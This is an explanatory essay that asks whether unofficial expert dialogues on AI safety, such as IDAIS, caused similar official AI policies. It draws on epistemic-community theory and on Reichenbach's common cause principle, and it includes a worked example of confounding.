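# Did the dialogue cause the policy? Epistemic communities and common causes in claims of influence on AI governance

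## What is claimed when a dialogue is said to have shaped AI policy?

Governments negotiate over artificial intelligence through ministers and diplomats, and produce official declarations, laws, frameworks and agreements. Scientists, scholars and retired officials from the same countries also meet privately, and sometimes publish a statement of what they agree on. These statements often resemble the official texts. Both warn, for instance, that people may misuse powerful AI systems or lose control of them. Organisers and participants of the private meetings tend to attribute the resemblance to their influence, and they may be right. But the experts who write the statements and those who advise governments often know each other and read the same papers, so similar texts could have appeared even if the meetings had made no difference.

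### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats call official talks between governments Track I and unofficial ones Track II. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, describes Track II as informal channels in which academics, former officials and civil society leaders explore matters that their governments may be unable or unwilling to discuss in public. These people speak for themselves, and nothing they sign binds a state. A recent example of Track I is the intergovernmental AI dialogue reported in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from the Concordia AI newsletter aisafetychina. The American and Chinese presidents agreed to set it up in May 2026, after a two-year freeze in direct official engagement on AI safety.

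The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a Track II dialogue on AI and security since October 2019. In *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026), the researcher Yaqi Li counts twelve rounds. The dialogue's most tangible product is a glossary that sets American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side. The two institutions published it in August 2024 and updated it in January 2026.

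### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are a Track II series with a more public aim. At each meeting, participants sign a statement asking governments and AI developers for particular measures. Four computer scientists convened the first meeting: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, both of Tsinghua. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu.

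FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, ran that meeting with Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Ditchley Foundation. FAR.AI wrote in *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* that the meeting was intended partly to "inform intergovernmental processes". The organisers set out to reach governments, so when they report influence they are also reporting that their project works. The Safe AI Forum now runs the series, partly on philanthropic grants such as the $450,000 over two years recorded in the Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*. The forum began inside FAR.AI and had become an independent non-profit by the time *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) was published.

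| Meeting | Dates | Hosts | Main subject of the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford | 18–20 October 2023 | FAR.AI, Center for Human-Compatible AI, Ditchley Foundation | Global coordination on safety research and governance |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Beijing Academy of AI | "Red lines" that AI development must not cross |
| Venice | 6–8 September 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute | AI safety as a global public good |
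| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | AI systems that deceive their makers or escape control |
| London | 17–19 April 2026 | Safe AI Forum, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

Sources give different dates for the first meeting. The organisers' own list, in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, gives 31 October 2023, the day the conveners released their statement. Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a press release from the same day, places the meeting "earlier this month", and ITU gives 18–20 October. The statement came out one day before governments opened their own AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, written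 for the magazine Noema, Nathan Gardels, a co-founder of the institute that later hosted the Venice meeting, even places the scientists' first meeting at Bletchley Park. This small error merges an unofficial meeting and an official one into a single event, so readers would not think to ask whether one affected the other.

Nineteen people signed the first statement and 32 signed the one from Shanghai. Most are computer scientists. Others are governance scholars, such as Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins, or work for AI companies, including Anthropic and the Chinese firms Zhipu and ByteDance. A few have closer ties to government than the term Track II suggests. An assistant chief executive of Singapore's media and technology regulator signed in Venice, as did Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. An official of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, signed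 the first statement.

In Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, the scientists first worked out a text among themselves and then presented it to people involved in policy. The Venice text, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), shows how specific their requests were. Its signatories wanted states to agree on registering advanced models and reporting incidents. Developers would have to submit a "safety case", a quantitative argument that a system is safe, before deploying any model above a set level of capability. The signatories also wanted states and philanthropists to fund research into ways of verifying each other's safety claims. In Shanghai the participants returned to several of these ideas, asking for mandatory safety evaluations, red lines that outsiders can verify and an international body to coordinate standards.

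The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London, according to Tsinghua University's Chinese-language account, *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), which reproduces the statement in full. The signatories predicted that non-state actors with minimal capacity would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They asked governments and developers to agree on thresholds of cyber capability above which a model must undergo testing and, where necessary, have its release delayed. They proposed setting these thresholds in a legal compact because they did not think voluntary commitments were enough.

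### Who claims influence, and on what evidence

Ya-Qin Zhang has made the most direct claim. In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), which FAR.AI published a week after the Venice meeting, he called the results and statements of IDAIS a "critical and credible source of references for many governments", including China's, in forming policies and regulations. He named no law, agency or passage. He is also one of the four conveners, and he was speaking in the organisers' own publicity. Given his career in Chinese technology, he may well know of uses that no public document records, but readers cannot check the remark. He also did not say what the governments would have written without the IDAIS results and statements.

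The organisers' account of the Beijing meeting is more modest. FAR.AI reported in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) that on the second day the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, and that the officials "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement". FAR.AI did not identify the officials or their ministries, or report that any of them later acted on the proposal. Officials who agree to meet famous scientists will usually be warm about their work, whether or not they later act on it.

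ITU makes a similar claim, which might carry more weight because it comes from outside the circle. It names the Ditchley and Beijing statements as examples of Track II texts that "have informed subsequent official (Track 1) negotiations", citing only one paper, by Siddiqui and colleagues (2025). *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* compared more than 40 policy and corporate documents from the two countries to find subjects on which talks might be productive. Such a comparison can show where positions overlap but not how any negotiator came to hold a position, so it gives little support to ITU's claim. The paper is also not fully independent of the dialogues, since its lead author, Saad Siddiqui, is a researcher at the Safe AI Forum and signed the Venice and Shanghai statements.

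Other accounts of the same years give no dialogue a leading part. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, wrote of a "surprising convergence" between Chinese and Western understanding of the risks. They traced it to developments inside Britain and China, and also mentioned the scientists' statements. Scott Singer, Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest, also writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), studied the origins of the China AI Safety and Development Association, a Chinese counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. They found years of manoeuvring by several well-placed policy advocates, who took part in many international forums and also had domestic priorities. Li is more sceptical still about the American side. He argues in China Focus that the researchers who attend such dialogues work largely apart from the analysts who brief Congress, so joint research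 seldom reaches American policymakers.

### Four grades of claim

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because words like "informed", "shaped" and "used as a reference" cover several different claims. It helps to separate four:

1. **Officials heard the idea.** Somebody presented the statement to them, or they read it.
2. **Officials cited it.** They named the statement or the dialogue as a source, in a document or a speech.
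3. **The official text resembles it.** The two share proposals, concepts or wording.
4. **The official text would have been different without the dialogue.** Governments would have written something else, or written it at another time.

The evidence that officials heard the ideas is fairly good. The organisers describe presentations in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, and they are unlikely to have invented meetings that so many people attended. There is also an official record of contact in Shanghai, where the city's party secretary, Chen Jining, met Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner and a signatory of the Shanghai statement, on 24 July 2025, while the dialogue was under way. But Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) presents Hinton and the other guests as experts attending the World AI Conference, the large industry event that followed.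 The conference gave Hinton another reason to be in the city and Chen another reason to see him.

Zhang's remark is a claim of citation, or close to one. The obvious way to prove it would be to point to a footnote, speech or drafting paper in which an official names IDAIS, but Zhang offered none.

Resemblance is the easiest to document. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024), a survey of what experts and officials in the two countries have said about extreme risks, sets passages from IDAIS statements next to the Bletchley Declaration, which governments agreed at the 2023 summit. The declaration refers to "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control", and one of the IDAIS passages refers to "misuse and loss of control". The wording is similar, but that IDAIS passage comes from the 2024 meeting in Beijing, four months after the summit, so if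 one text borrowed from the other, the scientists borrowed from the governments. Timing is also a difficulty for the Shanghai statement, which its signatories finished in the same days that the World AI Conference released a Global AI Governance Action Plan with detailed safety proposals of its own, as aisafetychina reported in *Special Edition*. The plan's drafters are unlikely to have waited for the scientists' final text.

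Only the last of the four claims, direct influence, is about cause. It means that the official text, or its timing, depended on the dialogue. The other three can be true of a dialogue that changed nothing. An official may hear a proposal that her own staff made the month before, cite famous scientists to lend authority to a decision she has already taken, or produce a text that resembles the dialogue's because both drafting groups worked from the same research. Direct influence can also leave no visible trace, as when a minister drops a clause after a private conversation and never mentions why. Evidence of hearing, citation and resemblance is still worth collecting, but each supports direct influence only to the extent that it would be surprising if the dialogue had made no difference. Polite enthusiasm adds little support because it is likely whether or not the dialogue made a difference.

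### Counterfactuals, common causes and confounding

Suppose a woman and her neighbour both hear a frost warning in the weather forecast at lunch. That afternoon she tells him to bring his tomato plants indoors. He does so by evening and thanks her for the advice the next day. Even so, she may not have saved the tomatoes, since the forecast alone might have led him to bring them in.

Whether she made a difference depends on what he would have done if she had said nothing. An imagined case like this, in which one thing changes and the rest stays the same, is a *counterfactual*. The forecast led to her advice and perhaps also to his action, which would make it a *common cause* of both. Crediting her advice with an effect of the forecast would be *confounding*, the error of mistaking an association produced by a common cause for an effect of one thing on the other. His thanks do not show that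 her advice changed what he did, since he would probably thank her even if he had already decided to move the plants.

Both explanations can also be partly true. Perhaps the neighbour meant to bring the plants in after dinner, and her advice made him do it before the temperature fell. In that case, he acted because of the forecast but did so earlier because of her advice, and the timing may be what mattered for the tomatoes.

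A widely read paper, an alarming new model or a shared circle of colleagues could lead to both an AI dialogue's statement and a similar policy. Li remarks in China Focus that the researchers who take part in IDAIS are the same people who advise their governments. Supporters of the dialogues can argue that these researchers carry the statements to ministries. A sceptic can answer that they would have given the same advice had they never met. The overlap fits both readings equally well, as do most of the facts cited as evidence of influence.

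The question is how much an official text on AI, or its timing, would have differed if the dialogue before it had never taken place. Two possible explanations for the text are direct influence from the dialogue and diffuse convergence, in which expert and official opinion move the same way through many channels, none of them decisive. Both may have contributed to a given text.

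## What is an epistemic community, and do AI safety experts form one?

Diffuse convergence needs its own explanation, because experts in several countries do not give their governments the same advice by chance. Peter Haas (1992) offered one in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. He argued that governments turn to networks of experts when they face technical problems they do not understand. The experts explain the problem and often tell officials where their country's interests lie. Haas called such a network an epistemic community. If AI safety experts form one, it may have shaped both the dialogue statements and the official texts that resemble them.

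### Haas's definition

An epistemic community, as Haas defined it, is a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that matters for policy there. They can come from different disciplines, and they need not be natural scientists. They share four things:

1. values, which give them a reason to act in public affairs;
2. causal beliefs about what produces the main problems in their domain, from which they work out how possible policies would lead to the outcomes they want;
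3. tests of validity, meaning the group's own criteria for judging what counts as knowledge;
4. a policy enterprise, meaning common practices that address a set of problems, presumably because members think human welfare will gain.

Many groups have only some of these traits. Members of a profession tend to share causal beliefs but not values, while members of an interest group share values but not necessarily causal beliefs. In Haas's example, economists as a whole are a profession, but a school such as the Keynesians can be an epistemic community. He also expected members of an epistemic community to withdraw from the policy debate if anomalies undermined their causal beliefs, whereas an interest group would carry on.

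Haas was interested in the political influence of expert consensus, and he wrote that epistemic communities do not necessarily produce truth. AI safety experts could therefore form an epistemic community whether or not their warnings are correct.

### How experts gain influence

The process starts with uncertainty. A government may not know what a policy will do because the result depends on what other governments do, or because the policy has many consequences nobody can fully estimate. Officials then need somebody to explain how a physical or social process works, since raw data and guesses about other countries' intentions are not much help. They do not always realise this, and Haas thought it often takes a crisis to make them ask. Sometimes experts create such a shock themselves, with a finding that reaches the news.

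The experts then interpret the problem, describing its causes and effects and its links with other issues, and propose policies. Some tell officials outright what the national interest is, while others describe the problem in a way that lets officials work out that interest themselves. They can also rule out certain options as unworkable before officials choose. Their influence lasts longer when members take up posts in ministries, regulators and international secretariats, a step that Haas called institutionalisation. Officials whom the community has persuaded in one country may then persuade their counterparts in another.

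In AI policy, the process might begin when a new model alarms a minister, who asks a computer scientist whether such systems could escape human control. The scientist says that they could, and that an accident in a rival country would hurt people everywhere. The minister concludes for the first time that her government has an interest in its rival's safety practices. She sets up a testing institute and hires two of the scientist's former students, who draft its first rules. All of this could happen without anyone attending a dialogue, although a dialogue might help.

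Haas saw limits to experts' influence. The distribution of power between states restricts what they can achieve, and when they split into factions, politicians tend to settle the matter on political grounds. Officials may also consult experts to justify a policy they have already chosen, or to have someone to blame if it fails. Even then, the experts sometimes move policy towards goals the officials did not have in mind.

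### How to demonstrate influence

Haas ended his article with a research procedure, which he described as "straightforward but painstaking". To demonstrate that a community influenced policy, researchers should:

1. identify its members;
2. determine their values and causal beliefs;
3. trace their activities and demonstrate their influence on decision-makers at various points in time;
4. identify other credible outcomes that their influence ruled out;
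5. explore alternative explanations for what the decision-makers did.

Members' names may recur on delegation lists, or among the people who write background reports and brief diplomats. Researchers can find evidence of members' beliefs in interviews and in their early publications, speeches and testimony to legislatures. Haas also asked researchers to compare countries where the community was active with countries where it was not, and to compare the periods before, during and after its activity. He thought counterfactuals might help too.

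Claims that the AI dialogues had influence seldom cover the last two steps. Ya-Qin Zhang's remark about IDAIS, for example, covers neither.

### Criticism and revision

Dunlop's *Epistemic Communities* (2011) found some 638 works, across 54 disciplines, that cited Haas's article, but few of them used the four shared elements to identify a community. More often, they used the term as a metaphor for any group of experts who give policy advice. A writer who calls AI safety experts an epistemic community may mean it in either sense, so it helps to check which.

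Dunlop also distinguishes communities that form on their own in the research world from those that officials assemble, sometimes to justify a decision they have already made. Her examples include the Delors Committee, whose experts worked out how the European Union could reach monetary union, a goal that political leaders had already set. Such a committee's report will closely resemble the later policy, even though the goal came from politicians. An AI dialogue could produce the same pattern by *reverse causation*, in which officials introduce an idea into a dialogue that then appears to be its source.

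Dunlop considers policy outcomes a poor measure of influence, because experts are seldom active when officials make or carry out the final decision. She looks instead at how officials learn from experts, and suggests five pathways. The right-hand column below shows the kind of difference experts could most plausibly make through each one.

| Pathway | How officials learn | What experts may change |
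|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | They use new information to correct their view of what works | The choice of policy |
| Persuasion and socialisation | They come to see their interests, or the norms they should follow, in a new way | The aims of policy |
| Calculation | They use expertise for political advantage, or to make a decision they have already taken more credible | Details and timing |
| Legitimacy | They consult experts as symbols of authority | How other people receive the policy |
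| Unreflective | They adopt the ideas of a trusted, established group out of habit | The content of policy, without much debate |

Officials can move from one pathway to another. Dunlop found that European Commission officials dealt with their growth hormone experts in a calculating way at first, and that socialisation mattered more later.

In the same 1992 special issue, Sebenius (1992) raised a different objection in *Challenging conventional explanations of international cooperation*, pointing out that governments reach agreements by bargaining and that Haas's approach contained "practically no theory of bargaining". Sebenius proposed treating an epistemic community as a natural coalition of "believers" who try to grow into a winning coalition. They have influence when they change what negotiators see as the zone of possible agreement, the range of deals that every party would prefer to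 no deal. For example, two governments might both believe that AI systems should never copy themselves without permission but still fail to agree on inspections. Experts who found a way to inspect a data centre without exposing its commercial secrets would widen the zone. On this view, an official text also reflects what negotiators could get from each other, so it may look quite unlike the advice of experts who had a large effect on it.

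Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, objects that scholars usually treat a community as either existing or not. She argues that communities vary in strength, and that more cohesive ones are more likely to persuade. Professional training, personal relationships and a habit of settling disagreements internally help members present a united position. Cross also collects from earlier studies the conditions under which communities persuade officials. They do better when the issue is new or uncertain, when they have access to senior decision-makers, when they get involved early, when their rivals are less united, and when their goals fit the norms that institutions already follow. The last condition makes influence harder to establish, because officials whose norms already fit a proposal might well have adopted it without the experts.

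### Do AI safety experts meet the definition?

Haas's procedure begins with identifying the community's members, which is difficult for AI safety. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, compares membership to being a progressive or a conservative. Membership rests on shared concerns, so nobody can define it precisely. The signatories of the IDAIS statements are much easier to identify, and their expertise in computing and governance is not in dispute. But they are unrepresentative, because experts who disagree with a statement do not sign it.

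Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed account of the wider field. They analysed four places where people in the field meet and produce knowledge. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre where Ahmed worked, lists these as online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Ahmed and colleagues concluded that several overlapping communities had merged into one, and that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforced each other. They imagine a student who joins a campus group concerned with AI risk, goes to work for an AI company, and reads safety papers on the same forums in her spare time. Their idea of an epistemic community is looser than Haas's. It requires shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge, and they did not set out to test for common causal beliefs. They also largely left out parallel communities,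 such as researchers on AI ethics.

**Values.** Ahmed and colleagues trace the field's values to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and to longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is a moral priority. Frazier agrees that many members came through effective altruism, but also counts law professors and AI developers with quite different backgrounds. The IDAIS statements do not commit their signatories to either philosophy. The signatories clearly share a wish to prevent catastrophe. Few people would disagree with that wish, but the signatories give it an unusually high priority.

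The evidence that AI safety experts share causal beliefs is mixed. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports on interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. But more of them opposed standard views than McLean had expected, and the field seemed more divided on important questions than an outsider might think. Seventeen interviews cannot show how common each opinion is, but they are evidence of real disagreement. The publisher, FAR.AI, is a safety organisation that helped to run the first IDAIS meeting, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate that disagreement.

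Experts also disagree about what their subject includes. On a simple view, any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI counts as AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that this view is in tension with how researchers and organisations in the field talk. Some speak mainly of catastrophic risk, for example, and others treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering.

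Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that researchers who worry about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities. Haas would not count this against them, since he expected a community to set its own tests of validity. But the field seems to use more than one set of tests. A professor who trusts peer-reviewed experiments and a forecaster who trusts carefully argued probabilities may reach the same conclusion without accepting each other's evidence. Haas's definition also requires members to withdraw from the policy debate if they turn out to be wrong. It is hard to know whether they would, because some of their main predictions concern systems that nobody has built yet.

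The IDAIS signatories share a policy enterprise that includes red lines, safety evaluations and thresholds for testing. The wider field is less united, and Frazier thought in 2024 that its influence would depend partly on whether it settled on a specific agenda.

The signatories therefore fit Haas's definition better than AI safety experts in general do. They share a policy programme and at least one strong value, and they broadly agree on what could go wrong. There is less evidence that they share tests of validity. If cohesion is a matter of degree, as Cross argues, the signatories are a fairly cohesive group within a field whose members disagree more.

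### Has the community influenced policy?

In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) reviewed campaigns between 2013 and 2019 and concluded that the AI community met, for the time being, all five conditions for influence that he drew from Cross. Its members worked on new and uncertain issues, had access to senior decision-makers, could point to quantitative evidence, got involved early and were fairly united. For instance, about 4,500 AI and robotics researchers signed a 2015 letter on autonomous weapons, and members of the community contributed to more than 30 national and international AI strategies.

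Belfield's "AI community" is much broader than AI safety. It includes engineers, campaigners and some other technology workers, mainly in the United States and Europe. Some of its successes had little to do with expert knowledge. For example, Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, an American military project, after 3,000 employees signed a letter of protest. Belfield attributes such successes to a shared culture and to the bargaining power of workers who are hard to replace. He was a member of the community himself, at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. He left open whether it would stay united, especially over military work.

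Five years later, Kalish (2025) reached a gloomier conclusion in *Existential Risk*, a thesis that compares the United States and China between 2015 and 2024 and asks why the AI safety movement failed to gain lasting influence on policy in either country. Kalish finds that the movement had many attributes of an epistemic community, and blames great-power competition for its failure in both cases. In Washington, the Biden administration was receptive at first, but political divisions, pressure for deregulation and strategic competition pushed safety aside. Chinese leaders supported ethical principles for AI and gave experts a role in official institutions, but put ideological conformity and national security first.

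That explanation fits Haas's warning about the distribution of power. But the United States and China compete mainly with each other, so comparing them cannot show how experts would have fared without that competition. Lasting influence on policy is also a demanding standard, and Dunlop would call it the wrong one. Belfield and Kalish can both be right, because experts may be good at getting a subject onto the agenda and much worse at keeping their preferred rules in force. If Kalish is right, though, the experts had less influence on policy over those years than the dialogues' supporters tend to assume, and any one dialogue could have contributed only part of that influence.

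### One community or several?

Like AI safety researchers, AI ethics researchers advise governments about harm from AI. They study problems such as discrimination by automated systems, and some think talk of extinction distracts from the people AI is already hurting. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2026) tried to measure how separate the two groups are. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025, used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics, and mapped which of the researchers behind those papers had written together.

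In a study of co-authorship, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics. Few people connected the two fields, and the best-connected 1% of authors were on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher.

These figures probably exaggerate the divide. Roytburg and Miller labelled authors by the keywords in their papers and used the same papers to link them, so two people who write a safety paper together tend to receive the same label. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% fell into a mixed category. The 58% figure is also less striking than it looks, because it fell only to 52.9% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random. A better sign of separation is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% in a randomly labelled network. Roytburg and Miller also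 note that co-authorship does not capture every exchange of ideas, and that they left out journals and preprints.

A divide of this kind does not stop safety researchers from being an epistemic community, and it might even help to mark out who belongs. But it means officials hear from at least two groups of experts, both of whom may use the word "safety". *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) calls AI safety a "boundary object", an idea that different groups can use together without agreeing on what it means. Wang observes that the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* included discrimination and bias under safety, while a 2024 California bill was mainly about mass casualties and severe financial damage. An official text that promises "safe AI" could therefore have been influenced more by ethics researchers than by anyone who attended an IDAIS meeting.

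The divide between Chinese and Western experts bears more directly on the dialogues. Some leading Western scientists had warned of catastrophic risks for many years before opinion in China's AI sector shifted markedly. The Carnegie Endowment analysts dated that shift to the two years before August 2024. The later Carnegie Endowment study of China's AI safety association found that a small group of Chinese scientists had been concerned since the late 2010s. Their cause gained legitimacy in China when prominent Chinese figures attended the Bletchley summit and signed a global statement on the risk of extinction from AI, released by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit.

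The history so far fits two readings. In one, a Western community gradually became international by the process Haas described, in which ideas spread through conferences, journals, joint research and informal contacts. In the other, Chinese scientists had reached similar conclusions for their own reasons and used international events to strengthen their case in Beijing.

Haas suggested that people in different countries probably belong to one transnational community if they work together on a common policy agenda without any material interest that binds them. The academics who sign IDAIS statements seem to pass this test, although it is less clear whether signatories who work for AI companies do. Even so, a joint statement is mainly evidence of a common policy programme. A Chinese and an American scientist may want the same rule for different reasons, and one may reject the other's evidence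 for it. Such differences can matter. Dunlop found that European and American experts on growth hormones interpreted the same scientific evidence differently, and that governments used their advice to justify different policies.

How much the first IDAIS meeting could have done depends partly on whether Chinese and Western experts already formed one community in October 2023. If they did, the meeting brought together people who largely agreed, and their governments would probably have heard similar advice without it. If they formed two communities, ideas could have passed from one to the other at the meeting. The meeting may also have helped to merge them. If so, it could have influenced later policies through what its participants learned from each other, even if no official ever read the statement.

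### Many channels at once

Members of an epistemic community can reach officials by publishing, testifying, joining delegations, advising ministries, working for regulators and think tanks, and talking to former colleagues in government. Haas wrote that they do not need to meet regularly. He also cited the sociologist Diana Crane, who had studied international scientific associations and found that members' shared causal beliefs influenced outcomes more than the channels they used. An "invisible college" of experts spanned all the organisations, so the association was not necessarily the source of influence.

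When an idea can reach a ministry by several routes, it is hard to give any one dialogue much credit for getting it there. Suppose there are six independent routes, one of them a dialogue, and each has a 30% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88%. Without the dialogue, it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. The community as a whole makes it very likely that the ministry hears the idea, but the dialogue adds only five percentage points. Its real contribution could be smaller still, because in practice the routes are not independent. A ministry that ignores an expert's report may well ignore her at a dialogue too.

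So even a study that followed all of Haas's steps and found that AI safety experts had changed a policy would not show that IDAIS, or any other meeting, had made a difference. Conversely, a community without lasting influence could still have held one meeting that led a government to add a clause or act a month earlier. A dialogue is most likely to matter when it reaches officials whom the other routes miss, for example because two governments have stopped talking to each other. Its supporters would then need to show which officials it reached and that nobody else had already told them the same thing.

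## How can a common cause make a dialogue look influential?

Suppose scientists at a dialogue propose that companies should report serious AI incidents, and eight months later a government publishes a framework containing the same proposal. The match could have several explanations, and in some of them the framework would have read the same if the scientists had not met.

### Four histories behind the same match

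Arrow diagrams help to keep these histories apart. An arrow from one thing to another means that the first affects the second.

| History | Diagram | Official text without the dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue moves officials | dialogue statement → official text | Different |
| The community moves both | dialogue statement ← expert community → official text | The same |
| Officials seed the dialogue | dialogue statement ← officials' plans → official text | The same |
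| The community moves officials through the dialogue | expert community → dialogue statement → official text | Different |

If the dialogue influences officials, someone drafting the framework reads the dialogue's statement and adds an incident-reporting rule she had not thought of. If the expert community influences both the statement and the framework, experts have already been discussing incident reporting at conferences for a year. Those who attend the dialogue put it in the statement, and their colleagues who advise the ministry put it in the framework.

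Officials seed the dialogue when, for example, a ministry that has already decided on incident reporting asks a friendly professor to try the idea on foreign colleagues. The framework came out eight months after the dialogue's statement and cannot have caused it, so the diagram's arrows start from the ministry's plans. Those plans are a common cause of the statement and the framework, so the diagram has the same shape as the one in which the epistemic community influences both. But here the experts contributed nothing to the idea, even though they published it first.

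The dialogue is a mediator when the community influences officials through it. For example, experts might favour incident reporting for some time, but nobody in the ministry listens until famous scientists sign a joint statement at the dialogue. In that case, the participants did not invent the proposal, but the official text still depended on their meeting.

These histories can also combine. Experts may reach a ministry both through the dialogue and through other channels. In that case, the framework would still have included a reporting rule without the dialogue, but a weaker or later one.

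### Reichenbach's common cause principle

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach worked out how common causes produce associations in *The Direction of Time*, which appeared in 1956, after his death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives the details. Two events A and B are positively correlated if they occur together more often than they would by chance, that is, if p(A and B) > p(A) × p(B). Reichenbach's principle is that when this happens, A causes B, B causes A, or some earlier event C causes both. If C is a common cause, four conditions hold (the vertical bar means "given"):

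1. p(A and B | C) = p(A | C) × p(B | C)
2. p(A and B | not C) = p(A | not C) × p(B | not C)
3. p(A | C) > p(A | not C)
4. p(B | C) > p(B | not C)

The last two conditions mean that C makes A and B each more likely. The first two mean that once we know whether C happened, learning about A gives us no further information about B. In Reichenbach's terms, C *screens off* A from B. For example, a falling barometer often comes before a storm because a drop in air pressure causes both. If the pressure drops but the barometer is stuck, the storm is just as likely.

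Reichenbach's example was a theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights because they eat at the same restaurants. In the encyclopedia's version, the food is bad on 10% of nights. Each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 after bad food and 0.1 otherwise, so each is ill on 17% of nights. If their illnesses were unrelated, both would be ill on 2.9% of nights. They are both ill on 7.3% of nights, although neither infects the other.

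The principle applies to patterns over many nights and does not show what happened on any one of them. When both actors are ill, the probability that the food was bad is about 88%, so on roughly one such night in eight they fell ill separately. Similarly, the principle does not show whether a single dialogue statement and a single law that matches it had a common cause.

When there is only one case, people have to trace its history. British fish and chips and Japanese tempura both seem to descend from a dish that Moors cooked in thirteenth-century Iberia. Sephardic Jews took the recipe to Britain, and Portuguese traders took it to Japan. That route is the evidence for the shared origin. The encyclopedia points out that the example involves no probabilities, so it is not an instance of Reichenbach's principle. A claim that one dialogue shaped one declaration likewise needs evidence of how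 ideas passed from one to the other.

Counting matches over many years can also suggest influence where there is none. The philosopher Elliott Sober noted that sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen for centuries, so years with high sea levels tend to have high bread prices, although nobody thinks the two are causally connected. Safety proposals could likewise become more common each year in both dialogue statements and laws for unrelated reasons.

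### A dialogue that has no effect

An invented example shows how large a misleading association can be. Take 200 policy ideas, half of which are prominent among experts. A prominent idea enters the dialogue statement with probability 0.8 and the official text with probability 0.6. For an idea that is not prominent, both probabilities are 0.1. The officials never look at the statement, so once an idea's prominence is settled, its chances of entering the two texts are independent. On average, the ideas end up as follows:

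| | In both texts | Only in the statement | Only in the official text | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent (100 ideas) | 48 | 32 | 12 | 8 |
| Not prominent (100 ideas) | 1 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| All (200 ideas) | 49 | 41 | 21 | 89 |

The statement contains 90 ideas, and 49 of them are also in the official text. In probabilities:

p(official text | statement) = (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.245 / 0.45 ≈ 54%

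Of the 110 ideas that are not in the statement, 21 are in the official text:

p(official text | no statement) = (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.105 / 0.55 ≈ 19%

The organisers could truthfully report that officials adopted 54% of the dialogue's ideas and 19% of the others. If the dialogue's statement came out before the official text, they could add that 70% of the ideas officials adopted (49 of 70) had already appeared in the statement. But officials would still have adopted all 70 if the dialogue had been cancelled.

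The gap of 35 percentage points arises because most ideas in the statement are prominent (80 of 90), while most ideas outside it are not. The gap disappears once prominence is held fixed. Officials adopt 60% of prominent ideas both in the statement (48 of 80) and outside it (12 of 20). They adopt 10% of the ideas that are not prominent in both groups (1 of 10 and 9 of 90).

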